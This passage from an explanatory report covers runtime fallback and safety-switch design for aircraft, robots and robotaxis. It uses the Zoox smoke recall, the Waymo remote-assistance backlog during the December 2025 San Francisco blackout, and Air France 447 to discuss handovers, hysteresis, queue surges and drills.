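The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. To find the recoverable region, the software simulates that turn from the aircraft's current state and checks whether the aircraft would cross any limit before completing it. The weight λ rises from 0 towards 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of this region.

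The aircraft completed all 14 test points over five flights, although pilots tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. In another, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to bank across a boundary while the software held the aircraft parallel to it. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. These flights used a human pilot, so they do not show how the software would handle a learned controller.

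Blending the main controller's commands with the backup's avoids an abrupt change of control, but it can be harder to prove safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) warns that the two commands can cancel out. If a pilot steers left around a tower and the backup steers right, the aircraft flies straight at the tower when the commands are blended equally.

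### Testing the switch on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. Before any driving, they calculated the states from which each backup controller could recover, which took about 100 minutes per controller. During driving, the switch predicted the robot's position a short time ahead and handed control to a backup if no backup could recover from the predicted position. The researchers imitated a fault in simulation by reversing the main controller's steering, and they injected faults at random on the real robot.

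| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, idealised simulation | Largest deviation, realistic simulation | Largest deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | Not tested | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The idealised simulation used the same equations as the safety calculation, and these left out wheel slip and motor delays. Looking one control step ahead was enough in that simulation, but with the same look-ahead the real robot ended up more than 11 m off its path. The paths also differed between the three columns, so wheel slip and delays may not explain the whole difference. On the real robot, only the longest look-ahead kept every run within 1 m. The drawback of looking further ahead is that the switch interrupts the main controller earlier.

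The researchers then let a neural network trained to imitate a human driver drive the robot around an urban test track. Over three runs with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. Excluding interventions at the start and end of the route, the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. The switch needed at most about 4 of the 50 milliseconds available for each decision. The result is encouraging, but three runs are few, and 0.6 seconds is shorter than the only setting that had passed all the earlier tests.

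### Minimal risk conditions, and why stopping is not always safe

For automated road vehicles, the usual safe state is a minimal risk condition. The standards body SAE defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car might pull over, or stop in its lane if it can no longer steer reliably.

Stopping removes the danger from the car's own speed but not from other traffic, and a stopped car can block people who need to get past. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke from a fire. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. Zoox describes it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

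The smoke hid an emergency scene that responders had not yet marked off with cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote Zoox employee then guided the car as it reversed, and responders placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt.

Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles on public roads. When NHTSA received the first filing on 8 July, Zoox had introduced interim measures to keep cars away from fires, but the software fix was not ready until 15 July, when Zoox released it. The stated defect is that the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The report gives no technical cause, so it is unknown whether the car was overconfident about what lay ahead. The car stopped only after it had entered the scene, where it could get in the responders' way.

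Zoox called this the only event of its kind in its fleet, but other companies' cars had caused similar problems. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones. It rejected the idea that such scenes are edge cases.

Developers should test where the car stops as well as whether it stops. The fallback must be able to sense its surroundings well enough to avoid stopping on a railway crossing or across a fire station exit, and there must be a way to move the car afterwards. Braking before the smoke would have been safer than braking inside it, but that requires a sensor or rule that detects smoke without relying on the driving software's confidence.

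Some systems have no neutral state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the F-16's backup was a turn. If a content filter shuts down, either every post gets through or none does. The developer has to compare the harm from each option before deployment, and the better option may depend on the situation.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping in cars since January 2021. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing down in its lane with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request, unless there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car covers about 360 m in that time, so the automated system has to keep driving safely for some distance after the request. A broader UN regulation, which would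 also cover driverless cars, was still a draft in January 2026. UN vehicle regulations bind only the countries that apply them, so a developer has to check the text and the starting date in each market.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as one optional way to achieve this. Under Article 14, people overseeing the system must, where appropriate, be able to stop it in a safe state. These duties cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but don't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU approval laws.

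The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to its system.

In the US, NHTSA handled the Zoox case through its usual procedure for safety defects. According to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, the regulator aims to finish broader competency standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's current term ends.

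### Switching back

A vehicle that has returned to its recoverable region is safe for the moment, but its main controller may be as faulty as before. In the braking example, the car stops about 6 m from the obstacle. Stopping puts it back in the recoverable region, so a switch that checks only for this would return control to the main controller. If the main controller still hasn't detected the obstacle, it accelerates and the switch has to trigger braking again.

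Moving off from a stop also has risks. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with NHTSA, concerned cars that could, in rare cases, start moving while no longer detecting a person lying right beside them.

Noise can cause much faster alternation. Suppose a car follows a lorry at a steady 36 m, exactly at the threshold, and takes ten distance readings a second. About half of the readings fall below 36 m, so control would switch around five times a second. The usual remedy is hysteresis, setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. If control returns only at a reading of 48 m or more, a false return requires an error of at least 12 m. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 m, that happens about once in a billion readings.

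With a true standard deviation of 10 m, however, it happens in about 12% of readings, or roughly once a second. The gap between the thresholds depends on the same error estimate that may have collapsed. Requiring every reading to stay above 48 m for three seconds deals with random errors, but a sensor that always reads 12 m too high would still pass, so an independent source has to confirm the distance.

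Jäger and colleagues used hysteresis on their robot, so the backup returned control only when the tracking error was well inside a zone where they had proved the backup was stable. In the realistic simulation, making this condition stricter had no consistent effect. They attribute this to the recoverable region being much larger than the zone, so a robot that had just recovered was already far from the point where it would switch to the backup again.

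The ASTM standard allows the safety monitor to return control to the unverified function once its behaviour has become acceptable. This is reasonable if the cause is known and has passed. On the F-16, the software gave control back gradually as the pilot turned away from the boundary. When the cause is unknown, a person should decide whether to return control, because software that failed to detect its own fault cannot be relied on to detect whether the fault has gone.

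The person deciding whether to return control to the main controller needs more evidence than its renewed confidence. The main controller can keep running in the background without acting, so that engineers or remote staff can compare its commands with the backup's and its detections with an independent sensor's. They should also know what triggered the switch and whether that condition has ended. If the main controller resumes control and fails again, the system should count the switches and, after a set number, stay in its fallback until someone clears it. For a car, this rule is safe only if the car has a suitable place to wait and someone is available to help. Either may be lacking when many cars stop at once, as the stalled Waymo cars in the next section did.

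## Making sure people can take over when many cases arrive at once

Cases often become difficult at the same time, so a company can't rely on staffing for the average number of handovers. A power cut, a flood or a bad software update can make hundreds of units uncertain in the same minute, and all their cases go to the same few people. A monitor that suspends the confidence threshold has a similar effect, because every case then goes to staff.

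### Why staffing for the average fails

Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each send remote staff one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them takes 1,000 × 30/3,600 = 8.3 hours of work every hour, so 8.3 people are busy on average. If the questions arrive independently, the standard queueing formula shows that a team of 12 is enough to keep the average wait under two seconds.

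Now suppose a power cut makes each car send six requests an hour, for a total of 6,000. Answering them all would take 50 people working without a pause. Twelve people can answer 1,440 an hour, so the backlog grows by 4,560 requests every hour.

The size of the backlog depends on whether waiting cases hold up new ones. In a content filter they don't, and posts keep arriving. After an hour, 4,560 cases are waiting. Once demand returns to normal, the team can clear only 440 of them an hour, so it needs more than ten hours to catch up.

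A car waiting at a junction sends no further questions, so the queue levels off, but by then most of the fleet has stopped. If each moving car sends six questions an hour, 12 people who can answer 1,440 questions an hour between them can keep only 240 cars moving.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Staff needed to keep up | Cars moving with 12 staff | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | Nearly all | Seconds |
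| 2 | 16.7 | 720 | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 25 | 480 | 22 minutes |
| 6 | 50 | 240 | 32 minutes |

Doubling the request rate is enough to stop more than a quarter of the fleet. At six requests an hour, 760 cars end up stationary, half of them within about seven minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

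*Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first full account, says Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars' requests for confirmation spiked, answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

According to Waymo, remote staff were slow to answer the cars. Outside experts had at first suspected that the loss of mobile phone service had cut the cars off from those staff. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

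Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled at a regulatory conference on 9 January, calling the figure a trade secret. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed it in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

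The filing cautions that the count includes stops for ordinary traffic, so dark signals caused fewer than 1,593. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. (It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars.)

The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the police, fire and emergency departments. Together, the two filings give this sequence:

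| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | First signals go dark; Waymo reports no notable problems for several hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
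| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city believes this is an undercount because staff were too busy to record everything.

The hotline for emergency services failed as well. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response.

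A staff shortage may not fully explain the delays. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could give 8,400 answers an hour, or ten for each of the 829 cars. During the blackout, requests may have taken much longer, fewer agents may have been on duty, or the queue may have worked badly. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long each took, so people outside the company can't tell which explanation is right.

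Waymo also says that its cars recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of situations. If so, most of the driving decisions were sound, and waiting for confirmation caused much of the harm.

### Whether the software change worked

Waymo added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the cause. At a city hearing in March, the company said that cars with this information don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

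Waymo's cars still got stuck in large numbers in two incidents later in 2026, but neither tests this change, because neither involved widespread traffic signal failure. On 4 July, heavy traffic after a fireworks show stranded dozens of the cars, and some ran out of power and had to be towed. Many people in the area also lost mobile service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman said that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once. According to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the mayor wrote that the cars had been struggling even before the fireworks began. Waymo responded that it had served other major events successfully, including World Cup games.

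On 18 November, several Waymo cars blocked traffic on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It paused the service at about 11 am. That looks like better preparation than in December, though a storm, unlike a substation fire, comes with a forecast.

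### Air France 447, a handover to one crew

A single machine can also give its operators too much to take over at once. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight in its final report (2012).

The aircraft measured its airspeed with three probes, which protects against the failure of one. But ice crystals probably blocked more than one at the same time, and the measured speeds stopped agreeing. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest break a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots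 had to take over, at night and in turbulence.

The pilots heard the autopilot disconnection alarm and saw a series of fault messages, a sudden drop in displayed speed and guidance bars that disappeared and came back. They received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, though the computers had detected it. The left-hand display showed a wrong speed for only 29 seconds. But the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It left its safe flight range less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

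The BEA's findings about the machine include the blocked probes, the missing airspeed message, and guidance bars that may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning was also confusing. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid and the warning started again.

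The investigation found that the pilot's inputs destabilised the aircraft, that neither co-pilot connected the lost airspeed with the procedure for it, and that nobody in the cockpit recognised the stall. The airline's training partly explains this, because the co-pilots had not practised flying manually at high altitude or using the airspeed procedure there. Other crews kept control after losing their airspeed readings in similar incidents, so the machine's faults did not make the crash inevitable.

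A handover message should state what has failed and what to do first. With unreliable airspeed, the usual first step is to hold a known pitch and thrust, which keeps the aircraft flying while the crew works out the cause. Designers also need to measure how long people take to understand the situation, not only how long they take to reach the controls. UN rules give a car driver ten seconds to take over, which would be too short for a fault as confusing as unreliable airspeed.

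### Acting without waiting for a reply

A default action keeps a unit from getting stuck when nobody answers its request. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if a truck gets no reply, it carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A minimal risk condition like this works only if there is somewhere to stop, and hundreds of cars may need a place at once. Waymo's cars keep driving by default in known blackouts.

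The main objection to sending staff fewer requests is that more errors may go unchecked. Suppose staff correct one decision in 200. At 6,000 requests an hour, dropping the check would let through 30 wrong decisions an hour, even though the queue and response times would look much better. The company can keep checking a random one in 50, or 120 requests an hour, which one person can handle. That sample would reveal a collapse quickly, but it would be slow to show a small rise in errors, because at the ordinary rate it would contain only about one error every 100 minutes.

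Outsiders can't tell whether a fall in requests for help reflects better driving or less checking. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to say how often their cars get help. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. This suggests that many requests are unnecessary, but not that the cars resolve them correctly.

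Human confirmation isn't fully reliable either. The senator's report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

The rule for when to hand a case to a person also changes in a surge, because each request delays everyone behind it. Longer delays favour letting the system act on less certain cases, just when the event behind the surge may have made its confidence least reliable. The company should therefore decide in advance which kinds of request can go unanswered and test those defaults on labelled cases.

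### Grouping and ranking the requests

If thousands of requests have the same cause, one person can answer them together. Marking a region as blacked out could replace most of the 6,000 hourly requests in the example with one decision. But a wrong answer then applies everywhere. During the San Francisco blackout, police officers were directing traffic at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop could have been wrong. Staff should confirm the shared cause with an independent source, such as the electricity company, and the software should still send them any junction that looks different.

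Ranking cases by danger puts a car blocking an ambulance ahead of one waiting in a quiet street. It may also free several cars with one answer because, as Smith observed, stalled robotaxis can block each other. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system.

But ranking does not add capacity. In the example, 760 cars would still be stationary, and low-priority ones could wait for hours. Certification can make this worse because Waymo's agents answer only the kinds of request they are certified for. A surge of one kind could overwhelm some agents while others have little to do.

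A car also can't detect that an ambulance two streets away needs the road it is blocking. City dispatchers may know, so their hotline needs staff who don't also work on the general queue. The Voice of San Francisco reports that, at the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted waits of about 50 minutes with the 30 seconds the law requires.

### Limiting the fleet and acting early

A company can also limit how many units run at once. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, adds staff or moves work to another centre. In the example, a company with 12 staff could run at most 240 cars during the surge without the queue growing. A permanent limit that low would leave 760 cars idle on ordinary days and could leave people without transport during an emergency. San Francisco's agencies instead ask regulators to require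 emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

Reducing the fleet during the emergency is cheaper but takes time. Reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, and cars returning to the depot still have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. Waymo said at the hearing that it had not paused service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

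Early warning helps only if someone acts on it. In the example, ordinary demand averages about 17 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of about 4. An alarm set at 40 requests a minute would almost never go off by chance, but it would go off within the first minute of a sudden surge to 100. The company would then have about six minutes before half the jam formed. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

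A gradual rise is harder to detect, and a limit low enough to catch it would sometimes suspend the service on a busy evening. The first response should therefore be easy to reverse, such as sending no new trips into the area and calling in extra staff. Those staff must already be trained and available, which costs money all year.

### Practising the failure

Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require joint exercises, on the road if necessary. A federal bill announced in July 2026 would require response plans and a 24-hour hotline for public officials, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

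Drills take staff away from live work and tend to repeat the last emergency. A drill based on dark traffic lights would not have prepared Waymo for cars running out of power in a traffic jam. The organisers should vary the cause and concentrate on the staff, network and depots that all the units share. They could multiply the simulated requests by six without notice, remove half the staff or cut the connection. They should record how many units keep working, how long the most urgent requests wait, and how often people under pressure give the wrong answer.

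Individual operators also need to practise under the conditions they would face when taking over, as the Air France co-pilots needed to. If the system rarely passes on difficult cases, staff can work through recorded ones, including some in which the system's explanation is missing or wrong. In at least one drill, staff should leave every request unanswered to test whether the default action is safe when the whole fleet uses it at once.
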